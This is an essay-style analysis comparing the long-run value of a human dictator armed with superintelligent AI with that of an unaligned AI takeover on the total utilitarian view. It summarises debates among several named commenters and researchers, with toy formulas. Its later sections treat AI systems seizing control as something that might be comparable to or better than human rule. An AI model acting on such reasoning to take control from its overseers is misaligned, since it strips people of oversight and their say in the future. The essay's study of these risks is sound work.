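Herd argues that secure power "probably purifies". In his view, people's behaviour and eventually their character depend largely on how safe they feel, and no ruler in history has been safe. Kings who lost their thrones risked torture and death for themselves and everyone they loved, and even the most successful grew old. A ruler with loyal superintelligent AI and no rivals would have none of these fears. In Habryka's account, Putin is cruel because his position requires it, and would stop being cruel once it no longer did. Herd adds that such a person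 would keep improving for centuries.

Herd argues that Russian nobles exploited their serfs mainly for money, and that some of the worst abuses came when a noble faced ruin. Sadism existed but seems to have been rare. Herd says that everything he knows about the period came from asking AI models. Many of the deaths under dictators came from ignorance. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. A ruler with superhuman advice and a galaxy of resources wouldn't need money as the nobles did, or be misinformed as Khrushchev was.

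If all this is right, it removes most of the reasons rulers have had for hurting people, but also most of their reasons for wanting more people, since machines would replace the workers and soldiers Ceaușescu wanted. A ruler who became kind could still be kind to just ten billion people, using only a tiny part of one galaxy.

If one powerful person gains control and keeps it for as long as they want, Herd puts the chance of a good to very good outcome at 90% to 99% and the chance of a truly horrible one at 1% to 10%. The first figure includes a substantial chance of something near the best possible. He counts a future as good if both the people living in it and most thoughtful people alive now would approve of it. A contented planet in an otherwise empty universe might well qualify, so his estimate is not the chance that a ruler would fill the universe.

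He addresses emptiness separately, asking, "How many galaxies can one person enjoy alone?" He describes dull eternities such as a universe of suburbs, or an Earth frozen in conservative habits with everything else left empty. He thinks a ruler is unlikely to choose anything so unimaginative and never change their mind, though he calls this an awfully weak way to reason. Elsewhere, he lists among the risks a ruler who wants an empty universe for solitude.

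The guesses from both debates can be put on one scale. Suppose that with probability $p$ the ruler fills the universe with suffering, and otherwise fills it with equally intense happiness. If suffering counts $s$ times as much as happiness, the gamble is better than an empty universe only when

$$s < \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

| Whose guess, and about what | Probability | Suffering can count up to |
|---|---|---|
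| Habryka: Putin enjoys cruelty for its own sake | 3% | 32 times as much |
| Commenter: a powerful person has more sadism than empathy | 10% | 9 times |
| *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*: a person is a CEV-monster | 5% to 50% | 19 times to 1 time |
| Herd: a truly horrible outcome | 1% to 10% | 99 times to 9 times |

MacAskill's tentative weight for suffering was between four and ten, so the gamble looks good at the low end of these guesses and doubtful or bad at the high end. But the sum exaggerates both sides, because a cruel ruler might torment only a few people and a kind one might create only a few. If only one in a hundred of the rulers who weren't cruel filled the universe, and the rest created only a few people, then even a 1% chance of cruelty across the universe would cancel the good.

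### The case against trusting an overlord

Herd and cousin_it draw opposite lessons from history. In cousin_it's view, the more absolute and less accountable a ruler's power was, the worse his subjects usually fared. King Leopold II, for example, treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly in the same years. Since the same man did both, cousin_it concludes that how rulers treat people depends mostly on how much more power they have than those people.

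Herd replies that Leopold wanted rubber, whereas a ruler with AI would need nobody's labour. But cousin_it points out that the early United States didn't need the labour of Native Americans either, and that went badly for them. Herd attributes their treatment to the demand for land, which a ruler of galaxies would have in abundance. In response, cousin_it imagines a ruler with plenty to spare for his favourite creatures, and asks why those would be existing, imperfect humans. The ruler could make new creatures, or keep some people and discard the rest, and nobody could stop him.

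On the total view, that last future might be excellent if the new creatures were numerous and happy. But cousin_it is asking here what would happen to people who already exist, and much of Herd's argument that generosity would take few resources is also about them.

Even a ruler who meant well could impose an ideology on everyone. He might put gay people through conversion therapy or try to create a New Soviet Man. If there were several overlords, competition would make things worse, because whoever spent resources on ordinary people would have less to fight with. Herd answered that intense competition would probably be brief, and that 1% of a rapidly growing economy would still make people richer than they have ever been. cousin_it thinks competition can use up any amount of resources, so there might never be a comfortable surplus from which to give the 1%, though this wouldn't apply to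 a lone ruler.

cousin_it says the only argument for a few overlords is that giving powerful AI to many people would be even worse, and he rejects it. He thinks sharing power with the people it affects has usually gone well, and he credits independence with ending the regular famines that killed many millions in India under British rule. He also doubts that a small group with AI could threaten the world, because the world's defences would improve too. Someone else's AI could cure a virus made in a basement, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. He expects ordinary people to use their AI mainly for self-reliance and small acts of resistance.

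Herd thinks this would require a defence against every weapon AI could ever invent. Otherwise somebody would have to watch everyone closely enough to prevent an attack, and the watcher would hold ultimate power anyway. Both of them would prefer that nobody built such AI, or that it acted on good values instead of obeying orders.

### The honest adviser

Herd imagines a ruler who grows mostly by talking with an AI adviser. Human advisers have always had reasons to flatter, but Herd expects a superintelligent one to flatter only on request. A ruler who has ordered it to soften its criticism will remember giving the order, so fooling himself this way is harder than ordinary self-deception. The ruler will hear people call him a tyrant, a child and a buffoon, and Herd thinks he will almost certainly ask the AI whether they have a point.

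According to cousin_it, no ruler would accept such an adviser. Rulers have always wanted yes-men, and the US government has already demanded that Anthropic's AI not restrict it. With an AI that always agreed, a ruler could come to see other people as less and less important, or even less real.

The real Putin is some evidence that honesty isn't enough. Stanovaya (2026) argues that the trouble with his decisions on the war in Ukraine is partly the selective information he receives, but also that they depend on one man with an unshakeable vision of how the world works. If that is right, better facts would do little to change his decisions. Herd could reply that his theory expects a president to be stubborn when he is at war and could lose power.

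Kings who inherited their power might be a closer comparison. A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* looked at hereditary rulers who had lived under little pressure, and judged that about half had turned out pretty well and that nobles had gained control of the others. The commenter hoped that an unbiased AI friend would sometimes prevent this. Another reader was suspicious of the pattern because the story of the just king deceived by his advisers is old, and people have had reasons to tell it whether or not it was true.

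An AI adviser that never lies can still determine what a ruler concludes. One critic of Herd's essay imagined an honest AI that points out contradictions in the ruler's statements and offers to help reconcile them. Another honest AI might tell the ruler, correctly, that he would feel happier if he read up on Confucianism, Christianity or Scientology. Herd expects most people's reflection to end in roughly "libertarian utilitarianism", with a large share kept back for their own projects, but the critic found this far too specific. Today's models do tend to reason in that style, which the critic attributed to the people who made them. A ruler's views about population might therefore depend more on the company that trained the adviser than on the ruler's own character.

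### Comfort, and requests that can't be undone

The same critic thought that comfort makes people complacent. People tend to improve morally through hard work and unpleasant feelings, which they usually take on because something has gone wrong in their lives. A ruler with endless entertainment might never feel the need. The critic compared the ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever they ask for and faces only the challenges they request, and who therefore seems unlikely to grow into the best version of themselves.

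Herd can answer that the ruler has a very long time, and needs to get curious only once. The critic had a reply to this too, which a little arithmetic makes clearer. Suppose that each year the ruler has a probability $\varepsilon$ of making the request that leads to a good future, and a probability $\delta$ of first making some other request that rules it out for ever. The chance that the good request comes first is

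$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \delta}.$$

If $\delta$ is zero, the good future arrives eventually, however small $\varepsilon$ is. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a thousand, it would almost certainly arrive within 10,000 years, a delay that would matter very little. But if $\delta$ is one in a hundred and $\varepsilon$ stays the same, the chance of ever getting there is only 1 in 11. A long life helps only if the ruler avoids irreversible mistakes, and one such mistake might be asking never to feel bored or guilty again.

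The damage could also come in small steps. If each change to the ruler's mind removed 0.01% of his remaining concern for other people, he might not notice any single change, but after 100,000 of them less than 0.005% of that concern would be left. Commenters on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* discussed trying out each change for a while, then restoring the old mind and letting it decide whether to keep the change. Short trials would be enough to catch sudden disasters, but catching slow drift would take longer ones. This safeguard could also block good changes. For example, an ancient Roman who let his original self judge every change might have vetoed the abolition of slavery.

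Another reader of the debate pointed out that plenty of people are physically safe and still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator might go on shaping the culture to make people admire him. Herd agreed this was a real concern, but thought the desire for admiration might help, because the easiest way to win people's good opinion is to give them what they want.

Herd replied to the complacency argument that the ruler doesn't need to change, because most people have more goodwill than ill will and only have to tell the AI to make people's lives better. This is more modest than the claim that power purifies, and easier to believe. But the AI could follow that instruction for everyone alive without ever creating anyone new. To fill the universe, the ruler would also have to want more people to exist, and goodwill towards existing people doesn't imply that.

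### What an actual ruler would do

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Habryka's post, doubted that Putin would reflect at all. He argued that people dislike changing their minds and may ignore an AI that tells them something strange or implies they are bad. He thought Putin might not even launch the first probes. Habryka found this hard to imagine, because Putin understands the value of intelligence and information and probably doesn't want to die. In Habryka's view, Putin could improve himself as slowly as he liked over centuries, and staying the same for that long would take effort.

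The best reply was that a person can become much more intelligent without ever questioning what they want. A cleverer Putin might be better at getting what he wants now, and could see a change in his values as a threat to those goals. Habryka was using Putin to illustrate what would happen with a powerful AI that kept Putin from making dumb mistakes. He had already conceded that he expects most worlds in which such a man came to power to be much dumber than that.

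Claims about ideal reflection are very hard to test because nobody has specified the procedure precisely. One commenter, who had worked on proposals for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), argued that a badly designed version could drive anyone mad, and that the result might depend more on the design than on the person.

Claims about actual people are easier to test, because researchers could survey them. Herd thinks that locking in one's current values is strange and that few people would choose it, whereas a commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* expects religious people to do it so that they can't lose their faith. Habryka suggested a simple survey of whether people would want to keep believing things that are false.

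Researchers could also test how much an adviser's framing affects people's conclusions. They could give similar volunteers the same facts about population ethics in different orders, or assign them AI advisers with different outlooks, and compare their views after a few months. If the groups' views diverged, that would count against the idea that each person has a single view they would reach after enough reflection. If their views converged, that would be some support for the idea, though a ruler might reflect for a million years rather than a few months. Observing what governments ask of the AI systems they buy could help show whether rulers want honest advisers.

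Herd's central claim is the hardest of these to test, since nobody has ever held secure and unlimited power. Experiments on power and empathy can give people only a little power for a short time. One of Habryka's critics noted that Stalin and the Kims of North Korea grew more brutal once nothing held them back, which looks like evidence against Herd. Herd can answer that they still feared plots and were still aging. But he could say the same of every cruel ruler who has ever lived, so history can provide little evidence for or against his theory.

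## Whether human rule would beat AI rule on the total view

Preventing human rule would help only if something better took its place. One alternative that worries AI safety researchers is AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend seize lasting control. Such systems might kill everyone alive, which would be terrible on almost any theory. But on the total view, ten billion deaths are a tiny loss compared with the $10^{30}$ lives in future B, the full universe, so the ranking of human and AI rule depends almost entirely on what each ruler would do with the galaxies.

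### Barnett's case that humans have no clear advantage

Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, argues that the total view gives no clear reason to prefer a future run by humans to one run by unaligned AIs, meaning AIs that don't share human preferences. On the total view, it doesn't matter whose welfare it is, so human rule would be better only if the AIs were less likely than humans to feel anything or to create others who do.

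Barnett argues that a sophisticated AI could well be conscious. Many people think octopuses and humans are both conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived before the Cambrian explosion, some 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different brains, it probably isn't rare. An AI's satisfaction would also count even if its goals were silly. Paul Christiano had suggested that an AI civilisation might resemble an automated PepsiCo, spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit. Barnett answers that the AIs might enjoy doing this. A human who wants a luxury watch also has an arbitrary goal, and gets real satisfaction from reaching it.

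Few humans are total utilitarians, and the desire for children is becoming less common. Barnett thinks people mostly create conscious beings to use them, as when farmers breed animals for meat. Many people also hold views that would hinder filling the universe with minds. For example, most want to keep natural habitats natural, so humans in control might forbid data centres on protected land that could have supported immense numbers of conscious AIs. Barnett knows of no country that has suggested forcing people to have children, which a strict total utilitarian might recommend. Romania's Decree 770 came close, but Ceaușescu wanted workers, so the example hardly weakens Barnett's point.

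In 2023 Barnett had already argued that people who got AI to do what they wanted would use it mainly to raise their own consumption. He thinks people mostly want a good life for their own household and care much less about strangers or later generations. Posting as MatthewJBar, he has also argued that people show little concern for the distant future, either in how they behave or in what they tell surveys. Climate change is one of the few long-term problems people do worry about, yet they have kept choosing cheap fossil fuels. If people stay like this, most new minds under human rule would be AI workers, as they would be under AI rule, and in both cases whether they felt anything would depend on whether conscious workers were cheaper to run than unconscious ones.

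Humans might also be too few to produce the most total welfare. Even if AI makes a small human population very rich, a much larger population of poorer AIs could have more. For example, ten billion humans at welfare 100 have a total welfare of $10^{12}$, while a trillion AIs at welfare 50 have fifty times as much.

Barnett concludes that work to align AI with human preferences is plausibly close to neutral on the total view. In the comments, he puts the chance that it is harmful by that standard above 30%. He supports it anyway because it would help the people alive now.

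### Minds made on purpose

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, replied to Barnett that nearly all the value would probably come from people who set out to create good lives, not from ordinary production. Production would use a small part of the available computation, little of that would involve anyone's feelings, and nobody would have designed those feelings to be good. If deliberate projects got only 1% of the computation but produced 10,000 times as much welfare per unit as the factories that used the rest, they would still account for about 99% of all welfare.

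Barnett said he was thinking of consumption, which includes making oneself happy, and hadn't meant to claim that most value would come from AI workers. An AI that gives itself an intensely good experience adds as much to total welfare as one that creates another AI and gives it that experience. He saw no reason to treat selfish happiness as negligible.

Greenblatt objected that selfish people don't create many others, and he thought that some $10^{10}$ humans were probably "radically inefficient at producing moral value". Ten billion people at welfare 50 each have one part in $10^{20}$ of the welfare in future B. To match it through their own happiness alone, each would need $10^{20}$ times as much.

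The disagreement is partly about what technology would allow and what people would want. If one mind could use a whole galaxy's resources to feel proportionately more bliss, and selfish people wanted that, ten billion of them could use the universe about as well as altruists would. If there is a limit to how good one mind can feel, they would have to run many copies of themselves to get the same result, and most may not want to.

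Barnett saw the small number of humans as another reason to doubt that human control is better. Greenblatt answered that human and AI consumption would both be negligible next to the computation devoted to "optimized goodness". He also doubted that AIs would seek good experiences at all, since current training seems more likely to give them preferences about outcomes in the world than about their own feelings. Barnett saw no strong case that so much computation would go to altruism. Greenblatt wrote that they didn't seem to be making progress, and Barnett asked him to list his assumptions and conclusion in order.

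Greenblatt and Barnett could not agree on whether humans are more likely than AIs to create minds on purpose. Greenblatt thinks that over millions of years people will reflect, become much smarter, and converge to some extent on views like his own. He expects training to leave AIs with odd, specific values that give them less reason to do so. He also says the richest people already devote large fractions of their wealth to what they call altruism. That seems optimistic given Moorhouse and MacAskill's estimate that billionaires give away about 6% of what their fortunes could earn. Barnett has little faith in reflection and doubts that it would lead most people to the same views.

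Greenblatt guesses that, by his own values, control by other humans would divide the value of the future by 5 to 20, and control by unaligned AI would divide it by 20 to 100. Human control is four times as good if we compare the low ends of these ranges, and five times as good if we compare the high ends. Comparing opposite ends gives anything from a tie to a factor of 20. These are guesses about what he would value after long thought, which he expects to be only roughly utilitarian.

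Rohin, another commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, used a toy model to explain why humans should have an edge even if few of them are utilitarians. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values and humanity holds a thousand of them, one of which is utilitarianism, all with equal weight. Under human control, utilitarianism then gets a thousandth of the weight. Suppose an unaligned AI holds $S$ sets picked at random from the million. The expected weight it gives to utilitarianism is

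$$\frac{S}{10^6} \times \frac{1}{S} = \frac{1}{10^6},$$

a thousand times less. A single human ruler picked at random would do as well in expectation as humanity as a whole, but all the value would rest on a one-in-a-thousand chance.

Barnett objected that AIs wouldn't pick their values like this. Creating many good experiences is a simple idea, like building a pyramid, and many kinds of mind might arrive at it. Few humans care about it, which suggests that the human level of interest is not unusually high and that AIs could easily match it. AIs that learn from human writing would also know the idea, whether or not they adopted it. Rohin replied that humans probably become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, which AIs may lack. He noted that training adjusts today's AI systems in a separate step from their thinking, so they may not need anything like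 pain to learn.

Barnett and Rohin disagreed less than the length of their argument suggests. Barnett acknowledged some weak reasons to expect humans to be more utilitarian than AIs, and Rohin acknowledged that alignment work is plausibly harmful on the total view. Rohin still thought his reasons were much stronger than all of Barnett's combined.

Barnett and Greenblatt also had different AIs in mind. Barnett meant the systems that companies would build without any special research on alignment. These would still be docile and useful, and would differ from their users roughly as employees differ from an employer. Greenblatt meant AIs that had seized control from humans. The AIs Barnett described might be decent heirs but never take over.

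### Buying distant galaxies

Greenblatt's most specific reason for optimism about humans is trade. Suppose people with 10% of all resources want vast amounts of computation for altruistic ends, and people with the other 90% mostly compete for status. The status seekers might pay very high prices for land on Earth or for the coolest-looking stars, and hardly care about computing power elsewhere. The altruists could then buy most of the universe's computation cheaply. Greenblatt acknowledges that fashions could change and make computation a status good, but thinks this is unlikely.

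Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models such a market, and credits the model to MacAskill. Some owners are "bodhisattvas", who want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing beings of many kinds. Others are "rivals", who want just as much space for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or pristine emptiness. Everyone else is an "easygoer", who cares about the Milky Way and perhaps a few nearby galaxies. In an auction, the easygoers bid up the nearby galaxies, and the bodhisattvas and rivals split the rest. If there are $B$ bodhisattvas and $R$ rivals with equal wealth, the future has a fraction $B/(B+R)$ of its possible value.

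Now let $N$ owners be picked at random from a population in which a fraction $p$ are bodhisattvas and a fraction $q$ are rivals. The expected fraction of the possible value is

$$\frac{p}{p+q}\left[1-(1-p-q)^N\right].$$

The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one owner wants the distant galaxies, and $p/(p+q)$ is the share that bodhisattvas can expect if one does. The table shows the results for Forethought's example, in which one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, and for a version of Greenblatt's, in which one owner in ten is an altruist and there are no rivals.

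| Number of owners | One in 10,000 of each | One altruist in ten, no rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 25 | 0.25% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 9% | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 43% | nearly 100% |
| 100,000 | 50% | nearly 100% |

With one owner there is no trade, so the chance of a good outcome is the chance that the ruler is an altruist. An easygoing ruler who wants only the Milky Way won't sell the other galaxies, because nobody else has anything to offer in exchange. Greenblatt's argument could therefore hold for a world with billions of property owners without being a reason for optimism about a dictator.

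If altruists are as common as one in ten, 25 owners would be enough, provided they differ from each other as much as strangers do. Forethought warns that people who seize power together are likely to be a close-knit group with similar backgrounds, so 25 colleagues from one AI company might offer little more variety than one of them. Altruists may also be much rarer than one in ten. A bodhisattva needs the right moral intuitions, a good way of reflecting on them and the commitment to spend most of a fortune on the result. Forethought roughly estimates that between one in four and one in a million people have all three.

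Having more owners doesn't always help. If a tenth of them were rivals and only one in 10,000 were bodhisattvas, the bodhisattvas would get about 0.1% of the distant galaxies, however many owners there were. A very large group might also include someone able and willing to wreck everything, though Forethought thinks it unlikely that one actor could do this. The analysis weighs this risk against the benefits of variety and puts the ideal number of powerholders between 10,000 and a million, though its author suspects the true number is higher.

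Forethought considers trade between people who only partly agree about ethics the most likely route to a very good future, and lists intense concentration of power among the things that could block it. Trade could fail even with many owners if a majority banned the most valuable uses of resources, much as most rich countries now ban MDMA. AIs would face the same problem. If a single system or a million copies of it with identical goals took over, an AI that cared about happy minds would have nobody to buy a galaxy from.

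### The kind of human, and the kind of AI, that takes over

Greenblatt mostly compared unaligned AIs with humanity as a whole. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, a set of rough notes by Tom Davidson from January 2025, instead compared such AIs with the sort of person who would take over the world.

Davidson expects the average AI to be nicer than the average human. Evolution favored humans who were selfish when they could get away with it, whereas developers reward AIs for being kind and helpful, and can watch far more of what they do. But the average human doesn't seize the world, and the average AI may not either, so the relevant comparison is between the humans and AIs that would.

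A takeover would show that an AI's makers had failed to teach it to obey and respect the law. It would be weaker evidence of how the AI would use the galaxies, because an AI can want good things and still break the rules to get them. But nobody knows much about what AIs will value, so the ones that take over could be far worse than average. A person who seizes the world probably has "dark triad" traits, psychologists' term for narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness. People are also more likely than AIs to want revenge or enjoy cruelty. Davidson grants that a secure ruler would have fewer reasons to mistreat anyone, but leans towards preferring the AI. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, an edited version of Davidson's piece, reaches the same tentative conclusion.

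The most important point in the notes for the total view is a worry about training. Davidson expects future AIs to learn mostly from automated tasks, such as writing software, which reward steady progress and doing only what the task needs. An AI with only those drives might fill the galaxies with excellent machinery but no minds to enjoy it. He thinks AIs trained mostly this way could waste large parts of the future but would still create a lot of value, because they would also have had some training in kindness.

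Several commenters thought this was too hopeful. One argued that Davidson is right only if alignment turns out to be easy. If it is hard, training that rewards results can leave an AI with goals its makers never wanted, and an AI that took over would probably have such goals. Another commenter pointed out, in Davidson's favour, that extra work on alignment matters only in close cases, so we should compare a world where people barely failed to align AI with one where they barely succeeded. An AI that was almost aligned would be more likely to keep some human values.

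The commenters on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* also disagreed about what would happen to other galaxies. One expected a dictator's universe to be worst where the dictator could see it, somewhat better within easy reach of his messages, and pretty good everywhere else. The commenter argued that power-seekers can have terrible aims for the people around them but rarely care what happens in other galaxies. A dictator would need strong preferences about places he will never see to ruin the whole universe, and the commenter thought that people with that kind of ambition are seldom so philosophical.

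A commenter replied that a ruler who doesn't care about distant people has no reason to let them have the matter. In the ruler's place, the commenter would send self-replicating probes to convert everything reachable into a form that stores energy well, to stay alive as long as physics allows, and would "most definitely not populate it with irrelevant monkeys". If the ruler did care about people existing, he would probably have ugly opinions about how they should live.

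Physics limits this reply. Fuel from most of the reachable galaxies could never get back to Earth, so a ruler would have reason to strip them only if he were willing to send copies of himself with the probes. The hopeful commenter's argument also has a gap, because someone has to launch ships to fill the galaxies with people. An indifferent ruler with total control would lead to a good universe only if he let those ships go.

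One commenter argued that a dictator would need other people, at least nearby, because most human desires, including a tyrant's desire to see everyone cower, require other humans. Someone replied that AIs could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than any human companion, so an uncaring dictator might replace everyone. On the total view, this need not be a loss if the replacements can be happy and the dictator makes enough of them.

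One commenter added that a bad human ruler is easier to recover from than a bad AI, because humans can die or be persuaded. Davidson objected that a ruler would ask his AI how to cement his power. The commenter agreed, but still thought a human's mind would be easier to change. If so, a human-ruled universe is more likely to eventually fill with people, though more galaxies would move out of reach in the meantime.

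### A formula for comparing them

The arguments fit into a simple formula. Let $P$ be the chance that a ruler creates vast numbers of minds, $s$ the share of the reachable resources the ruler uses for them, and $w$ the welfare those minds get from each unit of resources. The expected value of the ruler's future is

$$E = P \times s \times w.$$

Let $w = 1$ be the welfare per unit in future B, so that a ruler certain to create B scores 1. The numbers here are illustrative and are not estimates. Suppose a human ruler has a 20% chance of creating many minds and would use half the resources for them, at $w = 1$. The human's score is $0.2 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.10$. Suppose an AI has only a 5% chance but would use 90% of the resources, also at $w = 1$. The AI's score is 0.045, so the human's is about 2.2 times as high. Each row of the table changes only the assumptions stated in that row.

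| Change to the starting numbers | Human ruler | AI | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.045 | human |
| AI uses all the resources | 0.10 | 0.05 | human |
| Human's chance falls to 5% | 0.025 | 0.045 | AI |
| Human gives away only 1% of the resources | 0.002 | 0.045 | AI |
| AI's minds get 10 times the welfare per unit | 0.10 | 0.45 | AI |
| Both rulers' minds get 10 times the welfare | 1.0 | 0.45 | human |
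| AI's minds get a hundredth of the welfare | 0.10 | 0.00045 | human |

Of the two shares of resources, only the human's can change the ranking, because the AI's is already close to its maximum. A human ruler who gives 1% to charity out of habit would lose most of the value, even if that charity were certain. The human's lead, a factor of 2.2, is also small given how little anyone knows about $P$.

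Welfare per unit perhaps has the widest range. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes biological minds as a small corner of the space of possible minds, and argues that mass-produced digital minds could gain vast benefits. An AI might be more willing to build such unfamiliar minds, whereas a human ruler might insist on company that resembles people. But a human ruler with good AI advisers could build the same minds, which would remove the AI's advantage. Even two rulers who both wanted to maximise good experiences could build very different things. Greenblatt thinks that one of them, judged by the other's standards, could easily get only a hundredth as much value from the same computation.

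The formula leaves out cruelty, which counts mainly against the human if Davidson is right about revenge and sadism. Suppose that suffering gets ten times the weight of happiness, the top of MacAskill's range, and that a cruel ruler would spend half the resources on suffering as intense as the happiness in B. Each percentage point of risk that the human ruler is cruel then lowers the human's score by 0.05. At 1.1% the human scores the same as the AI, if the AI carries no such risk, and at 2% the human's future is no better than an empty universe.

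Multiplying three averages can also mislead, because the inputs tend to be correlated. A ruler who cares about creating good lives would probably use more of the resources and take more care over the minds. A 1% chance of a ruler who uses all the resources and reaches $w = 100$ would alone contribute $0.01 \times 1 \times 100 = 1$, ten times the human's whole starting score. The comparison then depends mostly on whether a human or an AI is more likely to be such a ruler, which Barnett and Greenblatt never settled.

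Rohin's toy model would put the chance of having such values at one in a thousand for a random human and one in a million for an AI. If the climb to power made human rulers ten times less likely than other people to have them, a human ruler would still be a hundred times likelier than an AI to have them. But if Barnett is right that an AI is about as likely to have them as an ordinary person, the AI would be about ten times likelier than the human ruler.
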